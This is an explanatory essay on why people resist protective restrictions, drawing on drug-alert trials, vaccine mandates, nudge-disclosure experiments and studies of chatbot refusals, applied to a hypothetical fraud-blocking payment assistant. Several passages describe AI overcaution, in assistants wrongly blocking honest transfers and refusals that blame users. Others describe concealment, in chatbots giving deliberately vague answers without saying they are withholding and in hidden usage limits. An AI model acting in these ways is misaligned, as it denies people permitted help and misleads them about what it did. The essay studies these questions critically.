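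Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a "nearly hard stop" in a randomised trial of 1,981 clinicians, published in 2010. The trial concerned orders that would combine warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take both. For one group of clinicians, the stop blocked the order unless they certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs, according to Penn Medicine. The other group got the hospitals' usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened.

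The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the nearly hard stop group, 57% of the 194 alerts succeeded, compared with 14% of the 148 alerts in the other group. The hospitals' ethics board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the new alert would so obviously work that a comparison group would be unethical. The trial ended early, after about six months, because four patients in the nearly hard stop group had waited too long for a drug they needed, though none came to harm.

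The firmer alert prevented roughly 85 more reorders than the usual procedure, with about one known delay for every 21 additional reorders prevented. Whether the benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many of those 85 patients would have bled, which the trial did not establish. The alert was working as designed when it caused the delays. The two drugs are dangerous together, but some patients, such as some people with HIV, need both anyway. A payment assistant following a rule that is nearly always right could make the same kind of mistake, for instance by blocking a large transfer to a new account on the day someone buys a house.

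The trial is weaker evidence about resistance. The alert restricted clinicians to protect patients, so it was not paternalistic, and the researchers measured orders rather than feelings. Clinicians still reordered the drug after 43% of the nearly hard stops, but some of those orders were justified, and the figures do not separate them from orders placed out of stubbornness.

### Why most alarms can be false

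A protective AI that looks for something rare can be very accurate and still be wrong most of the times it acts. Suppose one transfer in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a payment assistant blocks 90% of the frauds and only one in 1,000 of the honest transfers. Out of a million transfers, it would stop 90 frauds and about 1,000 honest payments. It would be right about 99.9% of all transfers, but about 11 of every 12 it blocked would be honest.

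The company and its customers would then see the same assistant very differently. Most customers would never be blocked and would have no reason to object. Those who were blocked would usually have good reason to be angry, like the ChatGPT users who were switched to another model after sending harmless messages.

Technology to prevent drunk driving has the same difficulty. In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to require new cars to have a system that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. Opponents call it a "kill switch". Suppose such a system wrongly stopped one sober trip in 10,000. A person who drove three times a day would be stranded only about once every nine years. If 100 million cars had the system and were driven at that rate, it would strand 30,000 sober people every day, including a few on their way to a hospital.

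The phrase "kill switch" also suggests that someone outside the car could turn it off. This fear is about who controls the car, so even a perfect detector would not remove it. Limiting the device to people with a record of dangerous driving would reduce both problems, because fewer people would have it and more of its alarms would be correct. Similarly, the Transportation Research Board recommended that courts consider seat belt interlocks for people convicted of drunk driving.

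### Telling dislike of control from anger at errors

Some evidence suggests that drivers have both reasons to resist. Day and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Rowe and others, which found that two sets of beliefs separately predicted whether drivers intended to override speed assistance: beliefs that overriding would sometimes be the safest thing to do, and beliefs about arriving sooner and enjoying driving fast. Most of the participants had never had speed assistance. Ghanipoor Machiani and colleagues also found that Californians worried about both the system's reliability and their own autonomy.

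Better sensors would help only with the worry about safety. Drivers who want the limiter to wait until they are 10 mph over the limit are mostly not complaining about errors, since a limiter that stepped in at 1 mph over would be enforcing the law correctly. Similarly, some people thought the newer seat belt device would work and still found it unacceptable.

A company that blocks payments could use its records to separate the two reasons. It often learns later which transfers were fraudulent, so it could compare the customers it protected with those it wrongly stopped. If the protected customers were nearly as likely to complain or leave, the problem would be the loss of control. If nearly all the complaints came from customers it had wrongly stopped, improving its accuracy would help more than explaining its decisions more politely.

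The two reasons can also be hard to separate within one person, because control protects against a machine's mistakes. Someone who insists on being able to overrule a speed limiter may be worried that it will misread a sign. If so, they should mind a hard limit less as the device makes fewer mistakes. Someone who values deciding for its own sake, as most participants in the experiment by Bartling and colleagues seemed to, would still mind even if the device never made a mistake.

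## Whether opposition turns into action

A customer who resents losing control of a payment may complain, switch banks, or do nothing. Vaccine mandates provide some of the best evidence on which of these to expect, because researchers have studied what people thought of the mandates, what they said they would do, and how many then got vaccinated.

Vaccination is an imperfect model of paternalism, though, because most vaccines also protect other people. In the experiments in *Vaccination as a social contract* (Korn, Böhm and colleagues, 2020), vaccinated people were less generous to unvaccinated people. *Coercion and Its Discontents* (2023) defends mandates partly as a way to stop people from harming others and from relying on everyone else's immunity. A company could not use either reason to justify a payment assistant that protects only its user.

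### Resisting the next vaccine instead

Betsch and Böhm (2016), in *Detrimental effects of introducing partial compulsory vaccination*, tested whether forcing people to have one vaccine would put them off another. They had 297 people play an online game with real incentives that involved two vaccinations. The first was compulsory for 144 players and optional for the other 153. The second was optional for everyone.

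Compulsion made players angrier if they already had a fairly negative view of vaccination. Among these players, uptake of the second vaccine fell by 39%. They could not refuse the first vaccine, so they seem to have refused the second instead. But refusing a vaccine in a game carries no risk of disease. The second decision also came directly after the first, so the experiment does not show how long such anger lasts.

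### What people said they would do

In June 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available, Sprengholz and colleagues asked 993 Germans to imagine that vaccination would be either voluntary or compulsory. Reactance averaged 2.54 on a seven-point scale under the voluntary policy and 3.44 under the mandate.

These averages combine opposite reactions. Among people who opposed mandates, reactance was 4.29 points higher under the mandate than when vaccination was voluntary, or 3.53 points higher if they had read why high vaccination rates matter. People who supported mandates felt more reactance when vaccination was voluntary.

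The researchers estimate that reactance lowered opponents' intention to get a flu vaccine by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale, or by 0.70 with the explanation. Across the whole sample, however, their figures imply almost no change in intention. The mandate raised reactance by 0.94 points on average, and each point of reactance was associated with 0.20 points less intention, a loss of about 0.19. Apart from reactance, the mandate raised intention by about 0.20 points, though that could be due to chance.

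The link between reactance and flu vaccination may also not be causal. The experiment randomly assigned the policy, but not how angry people felt about it. Someone who distrusts all vaccines would probably resent a mandate and avoid a flu vaccine, even if the resentment had no effect on that choice.

In November 2020 the same researchers asked 579 Americans about a wider range of actions. Some imagined a mandate for every adult and others a mandate for health workers only. For each extra point of reactance, the table shows how much the intention to take each action changed on a seven-point scale.

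| Intention | Change per point of reactance |
|---|---|
| Sign a petition | +0.81 |
| Join a lawsuit | +0.59 |
| Look for ways to avoid the COVID-19 vaccine | +0.59 |
| Take part in a demonstration | +0.46 |
| Get a flu vaccine (people who had not had one that season) | −0.52 |
| Wear a mask when shopping | −0.12 |
| Stay at home when ill | −0.05 |

Reactance was most strongly associated with signing a petition, the form of protest that takes the least effort. It was only weakly related to wearing a mask. Even people with the highest possible reactance would score about 6.3 on a mask-wearing scale where 7 means always. If anger about one rule does lead people to neglect other precautions, they don't seem to neglect all of them equally.

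In *Reactance revisited*, Sprengholz, Betsch and Böhm (2021) asked 973 Germans and 1,394 Americans to imagine that the vaccine was freely available, compulsory, or so scarce that they might have to wait a long time for it. People who did not want the vaccine felt more reactance to the mandate, and people who wanted it felt more reactance to the shortage.

The reaction to the shortage supports the view that people resist the loss of an option itself, because a shortage doesn't imply that anyone distrusts them. Some participants may have blamed the government for the shortage, however.

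The American participants also said whether they would have a chickenpox vaccine if their doctor recommended it. Those with more reactance were less willing under the COVID-19 mandate and more willing under the shortage. These effects, which the researchers describe as rather small, again depend on differences in reactance that were not randomly assigned.

### Willing, but not if forced

*Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2021) surveyed the same 2,653 Germans in spring and autumn 2020. Participants said how far they would agree to get vaccinated if the government only recommended it, and if the government made it compulsory and checked. About two-thirds agreed to voluntary vaccination both times. Full agreement under compulsion fell from 44% to 28%, although daily infections had risen about fifteenfold.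 People had apparently turned against enforcement rather than the vaccine.

Control aversion is one explanation, but Schmelz and Bowles suggest two others. Compulsion may stop people from thinking of vaccination as a moral choice, and it may signal distrust. More altruistic people were more willing to get vaccinated voluntarily, but not under a mandate. A payment assistant might also signal distrust, but it probably wouldn't cause the same loss of altruism, because few people accept fraud protection for the sake of others.

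They also built a model in which people grow more willing to get vaccinated as they see others do it. Compulsion weakens this effect, because a neighbour who had to get vaccinated may not have wanted to. Similarly, customers could learn something from seeing friends choose a fraud block, but much less from seeing a bank impose one on everybody.

*Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2022) reports on 2,018 people in Germany who had answered three surveys by May 2021. Only 3.3% opposed voluntary vaccination in all three surveys, but 16.5% opposed compulsory vaccination in all three. Three-quarters of that 16.5% were willing to get vaccinated voluntarily in at least one survey. Opposition to compulsion therefore lasted longer than opposition to the vaccine. This is weak evidence against the view that resistance fades, because Germany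 had no general mandate for people to get used to.

These answers do not show how many people would have disobeyed a mandate. Schmelz and Bowles deliberately asked whether people would agree with being vaccinated, not whether they would comply, so someone who planned to obey resentfully could count as an opponent.

The survey predicted voluntary behaviour well. In May, 73% of adults agreed to voluntary vaccination or had already had two doses. By late July, about 73% of German adults had received at least one dose, and the pace of vaccination then slowed sharply. Learning how people behave under pressure required a different kind of study.

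### What people did when refusing became inconvenient

In summer 2021, France, Germany and Italy began requiring a certificate to enter places such as restaurants and bars. People could get one with proof of vaccination, recovery from COVID-19 or a recent negative test. The certificates restricted people less than a vaccine mandate would have, because anyone could still refuse the vaccine and either get tested or stay away.

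To measure the effect, researchers had to estimate how many people would have got vaccinated anyway. Oliu-Barton, Pradelski and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake, health outcomes*, used a model of how innovations spread. A simple version is

new vaccinations = (p + qV)(C − V)

where V is the share of people already vaccinated and C is the highest share that the campaign would reach. The rate p describes people who decide independently, and q describes how strongly people imitate those already vaccinated. The researchers projected uptake without certificates and compared the projection with what happened. The weakness is that the model assumes no outside shocks. If the Delta variant frightened people into getting vaccinated, the certificates would get the credit.

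Mills and Rüttenauer (2022) used synthetic control to compare six countries that had certificates with 19 that did not. For France, the method combines several of the 19 into an artificial country whose vaccination rate had closely tracked France's before the policy. The gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. A shock that hits every country equally, as Delta roughly did, cancels out. But the estimate can be wrong if one country's policy affects its neighbours, and the method became unworkable once many of the comparison countries adopted certificates themselves.

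Karaivanov and colleagues (2022) used time-series methods to estimate how uptake would have continued from its earlier pattern. The table gives all three sets of estimates as Oliu-Barton and colleagues report them.

| Extra uptake, in percentage points of the population | France | Italy | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mills and Rüttenauer (to 40 days after the start) | 12.8 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Karaivanov and colleagues (to 31 October 2021) | 8 | 12.1 | 4.7 |
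| Oliu-Barton and colleagues (to the end of 2021) | 13.0 | 9.7 | 6.2 |

All the estimates are positive, though Mills and Rüttenauer's figure for Germany could be due to chance. The methods give different results on whether France or Italy gained more, perhaps partly because they cover different periods. None of the countries assigned certificates at random, and Oliu-Barton and colleagues caution that their analysis cannot directly establish cause and effect.

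Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the share of holdouts who gave in. They estimate that without certificates, 34.8% of the French population would have had no dose by the end of 2021. The 13 points that certificates added are 37% of that group. The same calculation gives 33% for Italy and 19% for Germany. The shares among people who could choose were probably higher, because the population includes children too young for the vaccine.

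Few people had expected certificates to influence them so much. In a survey from March to June 2021, cited in *COVID-19 Health Passes*, 63% said that certificates would make no difference to their decision about vaccination, and 4% said that certificates would make them less likely to get vaccinated. The review *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission* (2023) found more consistently positive effects on actual vaccination than on stated intentions.

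Many of those who gave in to vaccine certificate rules may never have objected strongly. According to the University of Oxford, Mills and Rüttenauer found the largest increases in vaccination among people under 30, and among people under 20 where the rules covered only nightclubs and large events. *The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (Zhu, Serhan and colleagues, 2023) describes a Japanese experiment that offered certificate holders freedom to travel between regions. Intentions to get vaccinated rose by 15 percentage points among people who felt ambivalent about the vaccine, but by only 3 points among more hesitant people.

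People can also comply with a rule without accepting it. *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate* (2021) reports American experiments in which requirements raised intentions to get vaccinated at least as much among people high in trait reactance as among others. Yet in one of the experiments, people high in trait reactance felt less obliged to get vaccinated when it was required, though the requirement apparently still gave them a reason to comply.

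### Why countries responded differently

France had the most room to raise its vaccination rate. When it announced certificates, 53.8% of its population had received a dose, compared with 61.6% in Italy and 62.5% in Germany at the time of their announcements. Mills and Rüttenauer found no significant effect in Denmark either, where vaccines were in short supply. A certificate rule can do little when most willing people are already vaccinated or when people cannot get a dose.

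The rules also differed. The French and Italian governments announced certificates for the whole country, while Germany introduced them gradually, at first only in regions with enough infections. Oliu-Barton and colleagues estimate that the certificates' effect in Germany became statistically significant only in late November, when the rules reached workplaces. This suggests that a firmer restriction got more people to comply, although people may also have been worried about infections that winter.

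Results also varied across Canadian provinces. A study reviewed by Zhu and colleagues estimated gains ranging from 4.4 percentage points in British Columbia to 8.2 in Alberta. It found no significant change in Ontario, Quebec or New Brunswick, and estimated a decrease in Prince Edward Island.

Russia is the main possible case of a backlash. Zhu and colleagues describe a survey in which about 27% of respondents said they might reconsider getting vaccinated if the government introduced QR-code certificates. Vaccination slowed during two periods when such certificates were introduced, and many Russians distrusted the system. But *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe* (2022) estimates that certificates in Russia were associated with a gain of up to about 118,000 doses per million people per month. Because these findings differ so much, it is hard to treat Russia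 as proof that certificates can backfire.

The second study also looked at mandates and found that daily doses rose temporarily in Italy but kept falling in Austria. It did not account for changes in how many doses people needed, so the Austrian result may not reflect resistance.

*How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors* (2026) reports that executive orders in the United States banning proof-of-vaccination mandates increased vaccinations. Perhaps some people became more willing to get vaccinated after a politician they trusted protected their right to refuse. If so, the same requirement could encourage vaccination in one place and discourage it in another, depending on who people think is behind it.

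### Costs that appear later

Studies of certificates mostly end within months, so they could miss resentment that affects later decisions. For a longer study of Germany's measles mandate, *Trust keeps anger at bay* (2026), Neufeind, Schmid and Schmid-Küpke surveyed people six times between about six months and about two years after the mandate began in 2020.

Reactance was low and changed little. Among parents, it averaged 1.89 on a five-point scale in the first survey and 1.82 in the last. Their support for the mandate fell slightly, from 3.80 to 3.56. These results do not fit well with Granulo and colleagues' conclusion that reactance is temporary, although any early drop would have come before the first survey. People who dropped out after the first survey had felt slightly more reactance than those who stayed, so the later averages may be a little too low.

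People who felt more reactance at the start were less likely to report, about 15 months later, a voluntary vaccination against meningococcal C, a cause of meningitis. The odds roughly halved with each extra point of reactance. The researchers estimated that the chance of vaccination was about 88% at the lowest level of reactance and 64% at the middle of the scale.

This study is the closest real-world parallel to the game by Betsch and Böhm, but it has only 122 observations. General distrust of vaccines is an obvious alternative explanation. The researchers partly addressed it by looking only at people with moderate or high confidence in vaccines, and found almost the same result. But everyone lived under the same mandate, so the study cannot show how many would have had the second vaccine without it.

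Evidence that COVID-19 mandates damaged trust is weaker. *From Vaccine Skepticism to Institutional Distrust* (2026) reports that confidence in vaccination has become more volatile since the pandemic, but the pandemic brought many changes besides mandates that could explain this. In *Delay discounting predicts COVID-19 vaccine booster willingness* (2025), about a quarter of vaccinated people who did not want a booster mentioned mistrust of the vaccine. The paper suggests that feeling forced may cause such mistrust, but does not test this.

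Interviews and written comments show that some people obeyed mandates while objecting to them. *COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates* (2022) quotes vaccinated staff and students at an Australian university who strongly opposed its mandate, including two who were unsure about having a booster. One vaccinated academic thought a university had even less right than an elected government to impose such a policy. A count of vaccinations would not show this objection to the university's legitimacy.

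Testing whether vaccine mandates reduce interest in other vaccines requires comparing people who had the COVID-19 vaccine only because of a mandate with similar people who faced no mandate. *Bidirectional associations between influenza and COVID-19 vaccination* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that people who had been vaccinated against COVID-19 were more likely to get a flu vaccine. That doesn't make a large loss of interest unlikely, because people who like vaccines tend to get both.

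Researchers may soon know more about what happens when compulsion ends. *Impact of vaccine mandates and removals on COVID-19 vaccine uptake in Australia* (2025) sets out a plan to study vaccination after governments in Australia, France, Italy and California announced and then removed mandates. Its main outcomes are doses, which may not capture other forms of resistance, such as seeking exemptions or voting against the politicians responsible. Intentions to sign a petition are a poor substitute for records of exemption requests or votes.

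### When obedience hides resistance

A rough calculation shows how far uptake of other vaccines could fall. Suppose pressure to get one vaccine adds 6 to 13 vaccinations per 100 people, as certificates seem to have done in Germany and France. Suppose it also reduces uptake of another vaccine among opponents of vaccination by 39%, as in Betsch and Böhm's game. About 14% of Germans opposed even voluntary COVID-19 vaccination in May 2021. If all of them would otherwise have had the other vaccine, there would be about 5 fewer vaccinations per 100 people.

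The real loss would probably be smaller, because many opponents would have refused the other vaccine anyway. But the loss could recur with each new voluntary vaccine, and a missed vaccination may matter more for some diseases than for others. So a measure can achieve what it requires and still do less good than it appears to.

A hard restriction would make this kind of resistance even easier to miss. The number of people who refused a vaccine was informative, but customers can't refuse a block on a transfer, so they all comply, however angry they are. They might then ignore the payment assistant's optional warnings, switch off its other protections, or move their savings to a bank that doesn't use it. The company could check by comparing how often customers follow warnings after a block with how often similar customers who were never blocked follow them. If the blocked customers followed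 fewer warnings, the block that prevented one fraud would have left them more exposed to later ones.

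## Whether transparency reduces resistance

A company that wants blocked customers to keep following its warnings could try telling them more about the block. If people mainly resist illegitimate authority, this should help, because explaining a decision shows respect. Brehm's theory suggests it could also backfire, because people feel reactance only over a loss they notice, and telling them more could draw their attention to it.

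The result may depend on what the company discloses. A payment assistant's maker could tell customers four things:

1. That a restriction exists. The terms of service say that the assistant may block some transfers.
2. That it has just applied. A message says that the assistant has blocked this transfer.
3. Why it exists. The message adds that the block is there to prevent fraud.
4. How the system decided. The message explains that the recipient opened the account last week and that the customer has never paid it before.

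OpenAI publicly announced its safety routing, and Anthropic its hidden limits on Fable 5, but at first neither company notified users when these measures applied, so users could not tell when they were affected.

Most experiments on disclosure are about nudges, because nudges are easier to miss than hard restrictions. Most hard restrictions are obvious once they apply, as when a car will not go any faster.

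### Telling people about a nudge

The philosopher Luc Bovens argued in 2009 that nudges such as defaults "typically work best in the dark". Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested this with Carnegie Mellon University alumni and New York Times readers, who filled in a hypothetical form about their end-of-life medical care. The form already had an answer ticked for each of five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes. The ticked answers favoured comfort for some people and living longer for others. Some people learned about the default before filling in the form, and the rest learned afterwards. Everyone then filled in the form again with nothing ticked.

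| Share choosing comfort | Comfort already ticked | Longer life already ticked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet told about the default | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| Told beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Told afterwards, then chose again | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

The default kept more than half of its effect in both cases. The test was demanding because participants also learned from the disclosure that others had the opposite default, so nobody could take the ticked answer as expert advice.

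People who knew about the default chose comfort more often in both groups, and fewer of them left the decision to someone else (about 22% against 28%). This doesn't look much like reactance, because people who wanted to defy the form would have moved away from whichever answer it favoured. Disclosure seems to have made people think harder about what they wanted, although some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

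In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* (Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, 2018), students received €10 in real money and could give any of it to a fund that buys and retires carbon emission permits. Some saw a button with a default gift of €8. An earlier version of the paper, covering 214 students in Rotterdam, reports an average gift of €1.67 without the default and €3.24 with it. The average was €2.92 when students also read that the default was meant to encourage higher gifts, €2.49 when they read only that it might influence their decision, and €2.85 when they read both statements.

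The differences among the four groups with a default could be due to chance. But each group had only about 40 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a real reduction in the default's effect. If the measured differences are accurate, telling students only that the default might influence them removed nearly half of its effect, while telling them its purpose removed much less. The researchers had predicted this order because they expected a warning about influence to provoke more reactance than a good reason would.

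However, the researchers found no sign of reactance itself. Disclosure did not detectably change how much students felt the default threatened their freedom or how angry it made them, and students prone to reactance in general did not respond to disclosure differently. According to *Environmental Policy*, a doctoral thesis by Bruns (2019), the researchers later added students in Hamburg and again concluded that disclosure did not weaken the default.

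*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025), the most recent meta-analysis, combines 117 results from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. On average, disclosing a nudge made people slightly more likely to do what it encouraged, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). Disclosure had no clear effect on how people felt about the nudge, including whether they saw it as a threat to their freedom. An earlier version, *'Fear of the Light'?* (2023), covered 19 studies and found no difference in how well disclosed and hidden nudges worked.

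The small gain may not be real. Two corrections for missing studies reduce it to about zero, while another raises it to 0.40. It also disappears when the analysis includes only studies with a no-nudge comparison group. The safer conclusion is that disclosure usually does little to weaken a default. Defaults account for 88% of the results, and only two results come from field studies.

### Why these results may be too reassuring

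*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024), a review of this research, gives several reasons for caution. In the most common kind of experiment, the default encourages people to answer extra survey questions for no pay, which helps the researcher. Many participants also depend on the researcher's approval to get paid. When a message makes it clearer what the researcher wants, they may comply for that reason. One message said that following the default would guarantee that the researchers met their objectives. In another study, a disclosure message affected people's choices by itself, apparently more than the default did.

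Many participants also miss the disclosure or misunderstand it. In several studies, about half or fewer could correctly answer a simple question about it. In two others, about a third of people noticed that an option was already selected, and a disclosure raised that share to almost 60%. If a disclosure halved the default's effect on the extra 27% who noticed and changed nothing for anyone else, the average effect would fall by only about 13%, which most experiments would be too small to detect.

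Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016) offer another explanation for why disclosed defaults keep working. In seven experiments, they found that disclosure changed how fair people thought a default was but not how much it influenced them. They argue that people don't know how to correct for the influence, because a default makes them think mainly of reasons to choose it. If so, people who follow a disclosed default may not have accepted it.

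A disclosed default is also easy to respond to, because anyone who minds it can choose something else. People who learn of a hard restriction discover that they have lost an option and can do nothing about it. The lack of reactance in these experiments is therefore weak evidence about how people would react to a disclosed restriction of that kind.

### Finding out afterwards

The timing of disclosure seems to affect people's opinion of whoever set the nudge. In the experiments Michaelsen reviews, telling people in advance did not usually harm the nudger's reputation, but in two studies people thought worse of the nudger after learning about the nudge later. Steffel and co-authors report in The Conversation that people judged a default fairer when they knew its purpose beforehand, and were more interested in dealing again with someone who had been open about it. These effects were strongest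 when the default seemed to benefit society.

For a company that cares only about its reputation, the best argument for disclosing a restriction early is probably that hiding it risks making users angry about the secrecy as well as the restriction. Users of a popular chatbot compare notes, so a restriction that affects many of them is unlikely to stay hidden.

### Refusals with and without a reason

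Chatbot refusals are closer to a hard restriction, because the user does not get what they asked for. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 Americans each rated eight replies, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Each participant read a question with an assigned motive. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be collecting them for a coffee-table book or looking for ways to offend people. The participant then saw one of five kinds of reply:

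- A plain refusal, such as "I can't answer that."
- A refusal with an explanation.
- A redirection, which declined the request and offered information on a safer topic.
- Partial help, which gave general information but left out specific details.
- Full help.

The table shows how ratings of each refusal differed from ratings of full help, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Reply | How transparent it seemed | Frustration | Willingness to use the chatbot again |
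|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | −2.63 | +2.85 | −2.98 |
| Refusal with an explanation | −1.10 | +2.31 | −2.19 |
| Redirection | −1.77 | +2.27 | −2.25 |
| Partial help | −0.94 | +1.11 | −1.21 |

Explaining a refusal removed 58% of the loss in perceived transparency that came with a plain refusal, but only 19% of the added frustration. People could see why the chatbot had refused and still be annoyed. This fits the view that people resist the loss of options itself, although they may just have been annoyed at not getting an answer. People's supposed motive made little difference overall, so they were not much more patient with a refusal when that motive was harmful.

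Participants were role-playing and had no real need for the answers. A customer whose rent payment fails has much more at stake, and might care either more or less about the reason.

### Being liked and being open

Partial help cut the added frustration by 61% compared with a plain refusal. But the researchers designed the partial answers to be vague while appearing cooperative, and the chatbot never said it was withholding anything. These answers still scored slightly higher for transparency than a refusal in which the chatbot gave its reasons.

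People rated how transparent the reply seemed, but they could not know what it had left out. They did notice that they had received less than they asked for, rating partial help 1.34 points below full help on how fully it met the request. Some may have thought the answer was mediocre rather than deliberately limited. A company that used such ratings to choose how to refuse requests would end up hiding its refusals.

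The advantage might not last, either. Participants saw one reply to each question and rated it immediately. A real user would probably ask for the missing details, get another vague answer, and begin to suspect that the chatbot was avoiding the question. Someone who did not ask again might rely on an incomplete answer and end up worse off. Similarly, if a payment assistant showed a blocked rent transfer as "processing", the customer would stay calm only until the landlord called about the missing rent.

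The study can't show whether people liked partial help because it was useful or because it hid the refusal. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same partial answer and telling half of them that the chatbot had left out some details. If that half rated the answer almost as highly as the others did, a company could be open about withholding details and still be fairly well liked. If they rated it as low as an ordinary refusal, much of the appeal of partial help would have come from concealment.

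### Reasons that sound like blame

The effect of an explanation also depends on its wording. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 AI models and classified the refusals by the reason given.

| Reason given | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or wrong | 70% |
| No reason | 23% |
| The company's rules do not allow it | 6% |
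| The model is unable to do it | 1% |

A refusal that cites a rule presents the limit as the company's decision, while one that calls the request unethical blames the person who made it. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, whereas GPT-4o, an older model, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models, the share of refusals with an apology fell from over 90% in early 2024 to between 0% and 4% in early 2026.

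Even concern can sound like an accusation. Some replies to violent requests suggested that the user see a mental health professional, which implies that something is wrong with them. About 40% of refusals about suicide and self-harm described the request as wrong. Clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude, and the people asking may already feel ashamed.

Li and colleagues studied only what the models wrote, not whether users felt blamed. The requests in their study were also harmful, and some moral disapproval may be appropriate when a person asks how to injure someone. Disapproval is harder to defend when the system has misjudged an innocent person. A customer paying a builder might accept "we hold all first payments over £5,000 for a day" but be insulted by "this payment appears irresponsible". The first message also makes clear who made the decision, which the customer needs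 to know to challenge it.

### How an explanation could backfire

An explanation reminds people of what they have lost. In experiments by Granulo and colleagues, people resisted a ban more after writing about their losses. A message that dwells on the blocked transfer might therefore provoke more resistance than a short one about the fraud the block could prevent.

Disclosure may also provoke more reactance when the restriction conflicts with what the person wants. Chew (2023), a conference poster, reports that people who learned of a default that went against their preference showed more reactance than a comparison group with no default. Those with more reactance were also more interested in recording their wishes about end-of-life care, so it may have helped them. But a block always goes against what the customer is trying to do, so this comparison is more worrying than most of the nudge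 experiments.

A company that looks only at the average response to its messages could miss people who react badly. Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2025), in *Nudging*, found no harm from disclosure overall, but its effect depended on how long people took to decide. In a working-paper version, people prone to reactance who decided slowly were more likely to leave the default.

An explanation could also give the customer new worries. Suppose the assistant says it blocked a transfer because the customer's emails suggest a romance scam. The customer now knows it reads their emails, and may object to that more than to the block. A warning that criminals often pose as builders might frighten someone out of paying an honest builder. Neither Loewenstein's team nor Bruns's team looked for side effects like these.

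Finally, explaining how the system decides may help people get around it. A fraudster who learns that the assistant checks the age of the recipient's account will use an older one. Anthropic gave a similar reason for initially hiding its limits on Fable 5. But keeping the method secret also has a drawback, since participants in the experiment by Wuttke and colleagues felt much less in control when nobody could understand the AI's decisions.

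When disclosure weakens an intervention, that may be good. Michaelsen cites a study in which disclosure made people less likely to follow the crowd into a risky lottery, and another in which it reduced choices of luxury features for a flat but not of environmentally friendly ones. In both cases, people seem to have used the information to resist a push that may not have suited them. The pattern isn't consistent, because in a third study disclosure cut the share of people giving part of a bonus to charity from 62% to 50%.

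### What people are owed

Bruns and Paunov (2021), in *Why Policymakers Should Be Transparent About the Behavioural Interventions They Use*, suggest that disclosing nudges could help governments that avoid them for fear of a public backlash. This argument would fail if disclosure made the backlash worse.

Michaelsen describes two other arguments for disclosure that do not depend on how people react. One is that influencing people without their knowledge can be manipulative and so fail to respect their autonomy. The other is that citizens of a democracy should be able to examine what their government is doing to them. Michaelsen suggests that a nudge avoids being manipulative only if people know at least that it is present and what it is meant to get them to do.

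If hidden blocks were found to produce fewer complaints, a company that disclosed blocks only to keep customers calm would stop, but one that thought customers had a right to know would continue and accept the complaints. The right-to-know argument seems stronger for a protective AI, because hiding a block would reduce resistance partly by preventing customers from correcting a mistake or finding another way to pay the rent.

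A general announcement would not be enough for this purpose. Bovens distinguishes between disclosing that an authority uses a kind of nudge and making each use of it recognisable. A customer reading the terms of service learns only that some transfers may fail, so they also need a notice when one does. That notice would reveal little to a fraudster, who will soon realise anyway that the money has not arrived.

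It is less clear how much a company should tell people about its method, because full details could expose other customers to fraud. The company could tell a customer the main reason for a particular block and show the complete method only to an independent auditor. The customer would have to trust the auditor but could still dispute the reason given.

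## Whether consent and a way out reduce resistance

A notice lets a customer dispute a blocked transfer, but only after the payment assistant has made the decision. The company could also give customers a say in the decision. According to Brehm's theory, this should reduce reactance if customers still believe they are free to choose. The company could do this in at least five ways, each of which preserves a different freedom.

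| What the company offers | Example | What the customer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in advance | The customer signs up for fraud blocks | Whether to have blocks at all |
| A question at the moment | The assistant asks whether to hold this transfer | What happens to this transfer |
| An override | The assistant holds the transfer, but the customer can release it | Whether the hold stands |
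| A choice of protections | The customer must accept either a one-day delay or a phone call from the bank | Which protection to have |
| A say in the rule | Customers vote on which transfers to block | Part of a rule for everyone |

A vote may make a rule seem fairer, as it perhaps did in Stockholm, but it gives those who lost no more control over their own transfers. A customer who agrees in advance also has no choice when a transfer is blocked. Agreeing in advance can reduce reactance only if the customer still sees the block as their own decision.

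### A little control over an algorithm

People seem to need only a little control over an algorithm to accept it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, paid people according to how well they predicted students' rankings on a maths test. Participants could rely on their own judgment or on a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first experiment, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and 73% chose it when they could overrule it on 10 of the 20 students.

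A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much they could adjust the model's predictions. Among those who could not change the predictions, 47% chose the model, compared with 68% of those who could move them by 2 percentiles and 71% of those who could move them by 5 or 10, so most of the increase came from having any control at all.

These participants could refuse the model altogether. In a third experiment, about half of the 818 participants had to use its predictions unchanged for the first ten students, which is closer to a hard restriction. They were less satisfied than people who could adjust the predictions, although their results were at least as accurate. Some may have been bored, since they had nothing to do except look at the model's answers. People who could adjust by up to 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those who could adjust freely.

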